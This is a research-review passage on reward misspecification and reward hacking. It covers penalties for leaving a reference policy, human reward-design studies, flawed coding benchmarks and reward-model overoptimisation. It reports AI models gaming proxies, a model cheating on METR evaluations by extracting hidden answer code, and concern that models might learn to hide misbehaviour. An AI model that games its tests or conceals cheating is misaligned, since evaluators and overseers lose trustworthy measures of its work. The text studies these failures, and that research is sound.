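Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for nearly the same pair of traffic rewards. This is compatible with Pan and colleagues' result because the two groups measured different things. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the rewards moment by moment under an imitation of human driving, where fast traffic usually means short commutes. Pan and colleagues compared total rewards over whole runs of agents in training, some of which had learned to raise the average speed by not merging. A correlation therefore means little unless the designer also states which policy it was measured under.

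Pan and colleagues also asked whether a designer could spot a bad policy without knowing the true reward. For each of five tasks, they gave detectors a trusted policy of moderate quality and 10 to 23 other policies. One of the researchers had labelled the other policies as acceptable or problematic according to their true reward. Each detector compared each policy's actions with the trusted policy's, step by step.

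Each detector is scored by the chance that it ranks a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. The scores ran from 45% to 89%, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. In the pandemic task, the average difference in actions scored only 45% or 60%, depending on how it was measured, while the range between the largest and smallest difference scored 88%. Perhaps a few decisions cause most of the harm there, and averaging hides them. But the range was the worst detector in three of the four traffic tasks, so a designer wouldn't know in advance which detector to trust.

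### Penalties for leaving the reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to prevent the harm instead of detecting it. Their agents maximised the proxy minus the χ² penalty from the correlation bound. They also tried simpler penalties. The table gives the true reward, as the median of five runs, with the best type and strength of penalty for each environment:

| Environment | Proxy, no penalty | Reference policy | Proxy, best penalty | Trained on the true reward |
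|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the first three environments, all the agents began training as copies of the reference policy. The agents trained without a penalty therefore had a decent policy and ruined it by optimising the proxy.

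With the penalty, the same proxies led to better results than the reference policy everywhere. They must have contained useful information, even though optimising them freely was a disaster. If we take the agent trained on the true reward as the standard, the penalised agents achieved 84% of the possible improvement in traffic and 86% in glucose, but only 21% in the pandemic. (In the tomato gridworld they beat the standard, so it isn't a strict upper limit.)

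The type of penalty mattered a great deal. Penalising only differences in action choices, as developers usually do with language models, left the glucose and pandemic agents performing about as well as the reference policy. The gains in those two environments came from the penalties on visited states.

The strength of the penalty mattered too. The theorem behind the method prescribes a strength of √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues report results for a range of strengths, which makes it possible to work out what would have happened to a designer who assumed a particular r:

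| Penalty (in standard deviations of the proxy) | Assumed r | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99995 | −59.11 | −12.59 | −164.0 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 0.999 | −54.35 | −10.88 | −93.3 | 9.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | −1.35 | −10.99 | −55.2 | 9.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.5 | 9.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | −1.38 | −10.78 | −50.9 | 8.61 |
| 1 | 0 | −1.85 | −10.73 | −113.3 | 7.99 |
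| Reference policy | | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |

(These are all χ² penalties. The pandemic column uses the version that compares only states, which worked better there, and the others compare states and actions.)

The best strength was 0.2 in all four environments, and every strength in the fairly wide range from 0.1 to 0.5 had a median above the reference policy's. Below that range the results collapse, and the drop can be sudden. Even at 0.1, the five traffic runs had a standard deviation of about 30 thousand, so at least one of them must have gone badly wrong.

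For glucose, the agent trained with a penalty strength of 1 did much worse than the reference policy, even though an extremely heavy penalty should return it to that policy. The agent relies on a classifier to estimate how far it has moved, and errors in that estimate may be responsible. Whatever the cause, a designer can't assume that a heavier penalty is always safer.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the highest true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't do this.

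### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu and colleagues replaced the penalty with their max-min objective, in which the agent prepares for the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. They trained agents for nine values of r and recorded the true reward of each:

| Assumed r | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1,428 | −18.48 | −169.3 | 0.13 |
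| 0.2 | −1,313 | −16.31 | −150.2 | 7.79 |
| 0.3 | −750 | −19.27 | −118.3 | 7.68 |
| 0.4 | −733 | −19.21 | −113.5 | 8.24 |
| 0.5 | −1,034 | −13.75 | −125.1 | 7.38 |
| 0.6 | −1,323 | −13.15 | −95.9 | 6.65 |
| 0.7 | −1,399 | −11.01 | −51.7 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | −1,359 | −11.20 | −33.3 | 1.02 |
| 0.9 | −1,337 | −11.05 | −48.2 | 0.37 |
| Reference policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 |

(The traffic figures are on a different scale from those of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose reference policy scored −2,280, so the two tables aren't comparable.)

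Only 13 of the 36 agents beat the reference policy. Good values of r were around 0.3 and 0.4 in the traffic environment, 0.7 and above in the pandemic and glucose environments, and between 0.2 and 0.6 in the tomato environment, so no single value worked in all four.

However, Liu and colleagues chose r by comparing the agents' estimated worst-case returns, which requires no knowledge of the true reward. They settled on 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose and 0.4 for tomatoes, and all four agents beat the reference policy. These weren't always the best choices, since the glucose agent trained with r = 0.8 had a much higher true reward. For tomatoes, r = 0.2 had a better worst-case estimate than 0.4, but that estimate excludes places the reference policy never visited, and the agent trained with 0.4 spent the least time in them. Four successes out of four is encouraging,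 and the method is more usable than it looks from the table alone.

The poor results at low values of r are harder to explain. An agent trained with a small r relies very little on the proxy, so it should stay close to the reference policy. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results to excessive caution, but caution can't explain why the glucose agent trained with r = 0.1 did twice as badly as the reference policy.

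The worst-case estimates suggest another explanation, that training didn't find the best policy for the objective. On the scale Liu and colleagues use, the reference policy's worst-case return is 0 for every r, so an optimal agent couldn't score below 0. The agents they selected scored about −268 in traffic, −63 in the pandemic, −1.7 in glucose and −1.4 in the tomato environment. The theorem therefore didn't guarantee that these agents would improve the true reward, though all four did.

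When Liu and colleagues tested the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues, agents trained with it did far worse than the max-min agents on the worst-case measure, scoring about −19,600 in traffic and −5.3 million in the pandemic. Their true reward was better than that of the max-min agents in traffic and with the tomatoes, slightly worse in glucose, and clearly worse in the pandemic, where it fell below the reference policy's. The max-min agents are consistently ahead on the worst-case measure they optimise, but the evidence on the true reward is mixed.

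The two papers also report different results for the penalty in the tomato environment. With penalty strengths between 0.025 and 0.05, in the units of the reward, Laidlaw and colleagues obtained true rewards of about 8 to 8.6. Liu and colleagues never got above 0.84 with strengths between 0.021 and 0.05, although they reached 9.1 in their main comparison. Small differences in implementation can apparently determine whether the penalty gets the agent to water the tomatoes.

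### When the assumed correlation is wrong

Liu and colleagues also trained agents with one value of the correlation r and evaluated their worst case under others. If the real correlation is lower than the one used in training, more reward functions could be the true one, and the worst of them usually gives a lower return. The traffic agent trained with r = 0.3 had a worst-case return of −268 at that correlation, −2,795 at 0.1, and −22 at 0.9. For the agent trained with r = 0.9, the worst-case return fell from −9,330 at 0.9 to about −301,000 at 0.1.

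Overestimating the correlation did more damage than underestimating it. But the comparison at r = 0.9 is strange, because the agent trained for that value scored −9,330 while the one trained for 0.3 scored −22. With perfect optimisation, the first would have been at least as good. The same reversal occurs in the tomato experiment. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate r when nothing is known. That is reasonable for their algorithm, but moderate values may work well as much because they are easier to train with as because they are close to the real correlation.

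Liu and colleagues also trained the classifier for many more steps than Laidlaw and colleagues had. In the traffic simulation, this roughly halved the share of time that the penalised agent spent in situations the reference policy never encountered. With max-min training, that share fell to zero. In the pandemic and glucose simulations, the classifier detected no such situations for any agent, but Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed rare ones.

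### What the correlation leaves out in the pandemic

The pandemic results of Liu and colleagues contain a small version of Alice's lava problem. Their reference policy scored −12.01 on both the true reward and the proxy. The two rewards differ only in the political cost, so the policy appears never to have incurred it (assuming this cost can't be negative). In that case, the proxy agrees with the true reward over everything the reference policy does, and r is 1.

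In the experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues, the agents without a penalty had a median of −29.57, far below the reference policy's −12.26, even though a designer who measured this correlation would conclude that the agent needs no penalty. The theorem still holds, because it covers only policies that stay within what the reference policy does, and an agent without a penalty goes beyond that.

Knowing the right features helps more than knowing r. Liu and colleagues tested a version of max-min planning that considers only rewards linear in the proxy's features with non-negative weights. Within that set, its worst-case returns were positive, at 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic, so here the agent did have a guarantee. But when they recalculated the worst case using the true reward's features, the returns dropped to −0.12 and −0.17. In the pandemic, nearly all the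 weight in the worst-case reward was on political cost, the feature missing from the proxy.

This also makes the method a way of inspecting a proxy. If somebody lists political cost as a possible concern, the calculation shows that it is where the agent is most exposed, and the designer can revise the proxy before deployment. If nobody lists it, the agent has a guarantee that is worth nothing in the one respect that matters. (The linear agent did incur political cost, of about 4 points, but it gained enough elsewhere to have the best true reward of any agent in their pandemic comparison, −9.90.)

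### Repairing the proxy with feedback

The other approach is to fix the reward. Preference-based reward repair (Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2025, revised 2026) keeps the proxy and adds a correction learned from preferences between pieces of behaviour. The method uses a reference policy for comparison.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that IRD assumes that optimising the proxy gives near-optimal performance. The traffic benchmark violates this assumption, since the policy that optimises its proxy scores about 56,000 points below the one trained on the true reward. Even with the designer competence β set at only 0.001 per point, an IRD agent would calculate that a designer who wants short commutes is more than 10²⁴ times less likely to write this proxy than a proxy that leads to the better policy. If the agent's candidates include a designer who just wants fast traffic, it will be practically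 certain that she wrote the proxy.

Learning from preferences avoids this inference. If a person compares the blocked ramp with ordinary merging and prefers the merging, that preference is evidence against the proxy, and the agent can use it without assuming that the proxy was any good.

An additive correction is appealing because it can be much simpler than the whole reward. In the tomato gridworld, the ideal correction cancels the sprinkler bonus and is zero everywhere else. In the pandemic simulation, it is the political cost. In the traffic simulation, it has to replace the speed term with one for commute time, but it can keep the acceleration and distance terms. In the glucose simulation, it has to remove the treatment cost and add the entire health risk, so the agent might as well learn the reward from scratch.

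Comparing the agent's behaviour with a reference policy is a good way to find rewards that are too high, because the agent seeks them out and the person sees the result. It works less well for rewards that are too low. If the proxy wrongly penalises a useful short cut, the agent will avoid it, and if the reference policy avoids it too, nobody will see the short cut and object to the penalty. A random reference policy might find the short cut by chance, but it is a poor example of what to do.

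The preferences in these experiments were simulated, so the results don't show whether people would notice the harm in a short clip. A car parked on a ramp is easy to see, but a lockdown that begins a week too early looks much like one that begins on time.

Cao and colleagues (2025) studied residual reward models, which also add a learned term to an existing reward. Jiang and colleagues (2024) combined proxy rewards with corrective actions, where the person supplies a better action instead of judging between two outcomes. A correction contains more information than a preference because it identifies both the mistake and the remedy. It also demands more of the person, who has to know what the agent should have done, as most people would with the parked car but far fewer would with an insulin dose.

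*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* instead lowers the reward where the agent is uncertain. It explicitly assumes that the uncertainty bounds the misspecification. If that holds, the proxy minus the uncertainty is never higher than the true reward, and the agent can safely maximise it. But the benchmarks show why this assumption is hard to satisfy. The traffic agent can measure average speed almost exactly, but the error is in choosing speed as the goal, and confidence in the measurement can't reveal that.

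### When a bad proxy is worth starting from

Whether to keep a bad proxy depends on what else the designer has. With a decent reference policy, even a proxy that shares no terms with the true reward can be useful. In the glucose benchmark, the clearest case, an agent that minimised treatment cost without restraint was catastrophic for the patient, but an agent that pursued the same goal within the range of a conventional controller's behaviour achieved most of the available health improvement. The same proxy would be nearly worthless for reward repair, because almost all of it needs replacing.

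By contrast, one local correction would fix the tomato proxy completely, and a person can find the error by watching a single run. A designer who has no reference policy but has someone to compare runs should probably keep a proxy like this and repair it.

A proxy with a negative correlation under the reference policy isn't worth keeping in either case. Staying close to the reference policy would limit the damage, but following the proxy would still tend to make things worse. If the designer can label even a few dozen of the reference policy's states, she can usually detect a strong negative correlation and start again.

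It is harder to decide how to handle a proxy that looks fine under the reference policy but omits something that policy never encounters, as in the pandemic simulation. No correlation will reveal the omission, and a penalty helps only while the agent stays where the proxy was reliable. The designer would do better to run the optimised agent in simulation and see how its behaviour differs from the reference policy's. If she objects to a difference, she has found the missing term, and the rest of the proxy may be good.

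## How good designed rewards are in practice

Most of the simulated designers so far chose proxies much as the agent assumed they would. Inverse reward design (IRD) needs real designers to do the same, choosing proxies that produce near-optimal behaviour in training and making mistakes that are independent of each other. Several surveys, user studies and audits show how often people manage this. None of them tests a reward-uncertainty method, so they don't show how well any method works when these assumptions fail.

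### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners of reinforcement learning. For their most recent reward function, 92% had used trial and error, which means writing a reward, training an agent on it, watching the result and adjusting the numbers. (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, cite the survey for a second figure, that 89% of practitioners reported suboptimal rewards, but the main text of the original paper doesn't contain it.)

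The researchers then watched 30 people design rewards. The participants came from four American research universities and counted as experts if they had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a class that covered it in depth. Most were PhD students, and seven were undergraduates. Each had an hour to train the best agent they could, with a $10 bonus for finishing in the top ten.

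The task was a gridworld called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its goal is to be fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or quenched. The true reward gives 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise, and every available learning algorithm could learn from it. Participants could have used this reward unchanged, but 97% added rewards meant to guide the agent.

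When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 final rewards had an optimal policy that did as well as the true reward's, but only 14 had one when food and water were in opposite corners. So 53% of the experts submitted a reward that encoded the wrong task in at least some layouts of a very small world.

The distance between the food and the water matters because the agent can get thirsty on the way. In the smaller of the two grids, the food is between three and nine steps from the water. An agent that leaves the water has about a 73% chance of walking three steps without getting thirsty, but only about a 39% chance of walking nine. If the agent is also rewarded for not being thirsty, a long trip may not be worth the risk.

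One participant reasoned that being fed and quenched is best, being quenched is better than being fed, and being hungry and thirsty is worst. The resulting reward gave 1 for fed and quenched, 0.3 for hungry and quenched, −0.35 for fed and thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. The policy that maximizes this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns no true reward.

Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the participants rated how good it is to be in each state, although the agent adds up rewards over time and will collect a small one 200 times. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

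This was a single toy problem, and people might do better in a domain they know. But it was unusually easy because, unlike most designers, the participants knew the true reward exactly.

### Rewards tuned to one learner

A reward can also encode the right task but work only with the algorithm its designer used. Booth and colleagues trained a standard algorithm, Q-learning, on 5,196 reward functions for the same gridworld under different settings, and ranked the reward functions by the total true reward the agent earned during training. They compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12 when they changed the discount factor, and 0.11 when they changed the learning rate. In a smaller test with 107 of the participants' rewards, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from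 −0.08 to 0.25.

With one reward from that test, training produced about 232,000 fed steps under one algorithm and 107 under another. Because the totals cover all of training, they are higher when the agent learns quickly, so two rewards with very different totals might eventually lead to the same behaviour.

Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted by the researchers' definition, meaning that a reward they tried but didn't submit did clearly better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. The definition is broad because it ignores which algorithm the participant used. Some of the 15 may have tuned their reward to one algorithm, while others may just have chosen poorly among the rewards they tried.

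Either way, overfitting interferes with IRD, which assumes that Alice rejected other proxies because they led to worse behaviour. If she rejected a good proxy only because her algorithm learned slowly from it, the agent will treat that slowness as evidence about her goals. The agent therefore needs to know which learner she was watching. The learner also mattered in the benchmarks where only larger networks hacked the reward.

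### Driving rewards that prefer a crash

People who design rewards for published research have more than an hour to write them. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that apply reinforcement learning to self-driving cars. They included every such paper they found at a leading robotics or machine learning venue, plus some from venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily chose ten of the 19 for closer study, and when a paper left out details, they wrote to its authors.

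"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" proposes eight sanity checks for a reward function. The first four identify definite problems: unsafe reward shaping, disagreement with preferences that nearly everybody shares, the wrong tolerance for risk, and loopholes that agents learn to exploit. The other four cover warning signs, which are missing attributes, redundant attributes, trial-and-error design, and an incomplete description of the problem.

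The check on preferences compares a drive in which the car stays safely parked with one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Knox and colleagues could score both drives under nine of the ten rewards, and the drive that crashed scored higher under seven of those nine.

The check on risk asks how often a car may crash before the reward would rather leave it parked. Let p be the probability of a successful trip at which the two options are worth the same:

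score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying parked scores 0, a successful one-kilometre trip scores 100 and a crash halfway scores −50. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected score when p, the probability of a successful trip, is 1/3. At that rate there is half a successful trip for every crash. Adding the half-kilometre driven before the crash gives one collision per kilometre. For driving to break even at one collision per 100,000 kilometres instead, the penalty for a crash would have to be about 100,000 times the reward for a successful trip.

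None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine was written for a racing game, where this standard is unfair.)

Designers may keep the crash penalty in these rewards low on purpose, because an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move if the penalty is too high. Knox and colleagues answer that designers could start from a better policy, or raise the penalty gradually to its true value as the agent improves. I think the defence is still a plausible explanation of why the penalties were low. This matters for inference, because the penalty a designer wrote may then reflect what the algorithm needed in order to learn.

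An IRD agent could handle some of these rewards. If the best possible driver could finish every training route without a collision, and finishing earned more reward than crashing, the size of the penalty would not affect the best behaviour under the proxy. The agent would then be as unsure about crashes as Alice's robot is about lava, and a cautious planner would avoid them. But if even the best driver sometimes crashed in training, the low penalty could make it optimal to drive faster and crash more often, and the agent would infer that the designers accepted the extra collisions.

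The other common fault was reward shaping, which means adding rewards for behaviour that seems likely to help, such as staying near the centre of the lane. At least 13 of the 19 papers did this. Some forms, such as potential shaping, are safe, but none of the eight closely studied papers that shaped their rewards discussed any guarantee that the shaping was safe. One paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

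### Competence and independence

The evidence supports IRD's basic idea better than its model of error. In all eight driving papers that described how the reward was designed, the researchers had used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the agent drove well enough. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the papers, and suggest that this process had caught any that arose. A reward adjusted until the training runs looked right is close to what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had in mind, and Booth and colleagues say their own results support treating rewards as observations.

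A single number for designer competence, β, fits less well, because the same 30 people, with the same rewards, succeeded 83% of the time in easy layouts and 47% in hard ones. A β fitted to the easy layouts would make the agent too confident in the hard ones.

The agent could instead count only the layouts in which the designer saw the final reward tested. The software placed the food and water at random each time a participant trained a new agent, and 4 of the 12 possible placements use opposite corners. Somebody who trained one agent on the final reward therefore had a two-in-three chance of never seeing it tested with food and water in opposite corners. IRD can handle this if it has an accurate log of the layouts the designer saw. But only one of the ten closely studied driving papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run, so an agent relying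 on the published papers would usually have to guess the missing details.

The independence assumption looks worst, because most of the participants reasoned in the same mistaken way. If Alice collected rewards for Hungry Thirsty from ten colleagues and most of them rewarded the agent for being quenched, an agent that multiplied the likelihoods could become nearly certain that people want it to stand by the water. Seeing the route they were supposed to produce partly protected the participants in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* from such mistakes.

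An agent could at least learn to expect predictable mistakes. For example, a designer who rates how good it is to be in a state is giving something closer to a *value* than a reward. In reinforcement learning, a state's value is the total reward to expect from there onwards. An agent that knew the numbers were ratings of this kind might interpret them differently. Booth and colleagues propose building models of systematic errors on top of IRD, but don't build one.

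### Rewards written by language models

Language models now write rewards too. Usually, a language model reads a description of the task, often with the simulator's source code, and proposes several reward programs. Software trains an agent on each program, and the language model revises the more promising ones based on the results. The criterion for "promising" varies by method. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* lists twelve methods that include such feedback, and eight of them, in the versions it implements, rank the programs by the benchmark's own score.

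*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses typical measures. It tests a method on 35 simulated robot tasks and reports success rates, scores relative to human-written rewards, the number of training simulations and the number of calls to the language model. None of these involves asking a person whether the robot did what they wanted. On 20 tasks with two robot hands, agents trained on the method's rewards succeeded 67.5% of the time, against 45.9% with the human-written rewards. The method also needed about half as many simulations as Eureka, an earlier method.

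The language model writes several rewards for one task, and the method defines a component's uncertainty as the share of samples that lack it or something very similar. A term that appears in eight of ten samples has an uncertainty of 0.2. This score has little to do with doubt about the true reward. If every sample rewards speed when the user wants short commutes, the speed term still has an uncertainty of 0. A lava term that every sample omits has no score. The method uses the scores to discard duplicates and decide how to allocate simulations, and the trained agent never receives them.

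Sadikoglu and colleagues do check whether the learned behaviour matches the user's intent. Their motivating example is a four-legged robot that is supposed to trot but earns a high reward by pulling itself along on its front legs and dragging its hind ones. Their system, ROOT, shows videos of each trained robot to a video-language model, which compares the behaviour with the user's request and guides the next revision. In their evaluation, a model of this kind rated the final behaviour 4.14 out of 5 on average, against 3.56 for earlier methods. People preferred ROOT's robots in 51% to 63% of paired comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference.

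The video ratings are also a proxy, and the paper's results give reason to doubt them. For the trotting task, the paper also reports a simulator score, which multiplies together survival, speed, foot coordination and smoothness. One method scored 0.0% in the simulator and 3.94 out of 5 on video. Another scored 9.8% in the simulator and 4.61 on video, while a third scored 78.1% in the simulator but slightly below 4.61 on video. The simulator score may be too harsh, since a single bad factor, such as the wrong speed, can bring the product close to zero, but the two measures can't both be good guides to what the user wanted.

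*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares benchmark scores with human judgement. Two of its researchers watched videos of trained robots and rated how fully each had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation with the benchmark score of 0.78 on a set of robot-arm tasks, 0.36 on patient-assistance tasks, and 0.26 on humanoid-robot tasks.

Some of the low figures don't count against the benchmarks, because a person can't see contact force or exact speed in a video. But the study also has stronger evidence against them. Nine of 67 trained humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two hand-scripted policies earned about as much by hopping backwards or rocking in place. A robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it once pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300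 kilograms.

A language model can therefore design rewards that score very well on the benchmark but are still bad proxies for what people want. There were only two raters, and both helped write the paper, but few people would accept a robot that injures the patient.

### Test suites as proxies

For programming tasks, the proxy is usually a set of automated tests, and code that passes them all counts as correct. These tests can reject correct code or accept bad code. Rejecting correct code makes a model look weaker than it is and, if developers train on the tests, teaches it to guess irrelevant details. When the tests accept bad code, the model can exploit them.

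SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects, which experts had already screened for faulty tests. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems for OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and judged that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5% the tests required a particular implementation, in 18.8% they checked for features that the description never mentioned, and the remaining flawed problems had other faults. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

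The 138 problems were those that an OpenAI model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Such problems are a sensible place to look for tests that reject correct work, but the 59.4% rate among them isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500, and didn't examine the 362 outside the sample. It was also unlikely to find tests that accept bad work, because a model would pass those easily and the problem would never enter the sample.

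OpenAI also found that models from three developers could reproduce parts of the problems or their published solutions from memory. A model that remembers the answer may write good code, but its score no longer measures how well it solves new problems.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, with five engineers per task, engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). This sample is less skewed than the first because the filter checked every task, but neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

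This audit did look for tests that accept incomplete work. The engineers chose that as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model with an 80.3% pass rate must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of those passes may reflect incomplete work that the tests accepted, and others lucky guesses or memory of the original code. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

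According to OpenAI, programmers wrote many of the overly strict tests to check one specific change to their own project, and the benchmark reused them to judge every possible solution. IRD is meant to prevent this mistake. Read in the context it was written for, a test that imports `get_annotation` is evidence that the original programmer used that name, but weak evidence of what anyone else's solution should look like.

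### One model, three scores

A proxy that accepts bad work can also make an evaluation's result almost meaningless. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

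The estimate depends on how METR treats those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its recorded attempts are the same. METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. It believes, partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, that the model's abilities are not far beyond those of its best competitors, which makes the highest figure hard to take seriously. But counting every cheat as a failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried. (OpenAI had to approve the report before publication.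 METR says that this didn't change its conclusions.)

The correction also works only for cheating that somebody detects. METR says it could become more concerned if a later model appeared to misbehave much less, because the model might have learned to hide its misbehavior. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are meant to take a person 16 hours or more. These long tasks matter most here, and with so few of them, a few exploited tests can move the estimate by hundreds of hours.

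## Learned reward models and the disagreement between them

Developers can't write the reward for helpfulness as a formula or a set of tests, so when they train a language model to be helpful, they usually fit a *reward model* to human preferences and use it as the proxy. To measure uncertainty, they train a reward ensemble, which is several reward models for the same task, and see where the scores differ.

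### Fitting a proxy to preferences

People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then take a pretrained language model, give it an output layer that produces a single number, and adjust it until the preferred answers tend to score higher. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns a difference in scores into a probability. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, a person prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)), so a one-point lead gives a 73% probability and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

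Developers can use the finished reward model in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the software returns the one the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, developers use the scores to train the language model itself, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy (here, the model before this training).

Alice could have read her formula and noticed that it had no lava term. A learned reward model has millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can find a missing term by reading them.

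### Overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model optimises such a proxy very hard. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, and then optimised a language model against each proxy.

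The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d),

where a and b depend on the method, the proxy's size and its training data. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still held.

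Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion one, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. (In the traffic and pandemic simulations, by contrast, larger networks exploited the proxy more.) A KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

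The fall in the gold score implies that the proxy's errors are either heavy-tailed or systematic. If they were independent noise with a bell-shaped distribution, selecting for a high proxy score would waste some effort on noise, but the gold score would never fall.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) returned to the question with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Its scaling law also accounts for the amount of preference data and explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. In both studies, the gold model is itself a learned reward model, so the experiments can't detect anything people care about that the gold model misses.

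### How an ensemble penalty works

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried three ways of combining an ensemble's scores. The first takes the mean. The second takes the minimum, which applies worst-case planning to each answer. The third takes the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets how heavily disagreement is penalized.

Suppose three reward models score three answers to a question. (The numbers are invented, and λ is 0.5.)

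| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Off-topic | 4.0 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.3 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong, but in a neat list | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | −1 |

If only the first two answers are available, Model 1 alone picks the off-topic one. The mean does too, because Model 1's error is large enough to outweigh the sensible scores from the other two models. The minimum and the variance penalty both pick the correct answer.

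Every rule picks the neat list once it is available. All three models overrate it by about 3 points, so they hardly disagree about it. Raising λ doesn't help, because the scores for the list and for the correct answer have the same variance and so incur the same penalty.

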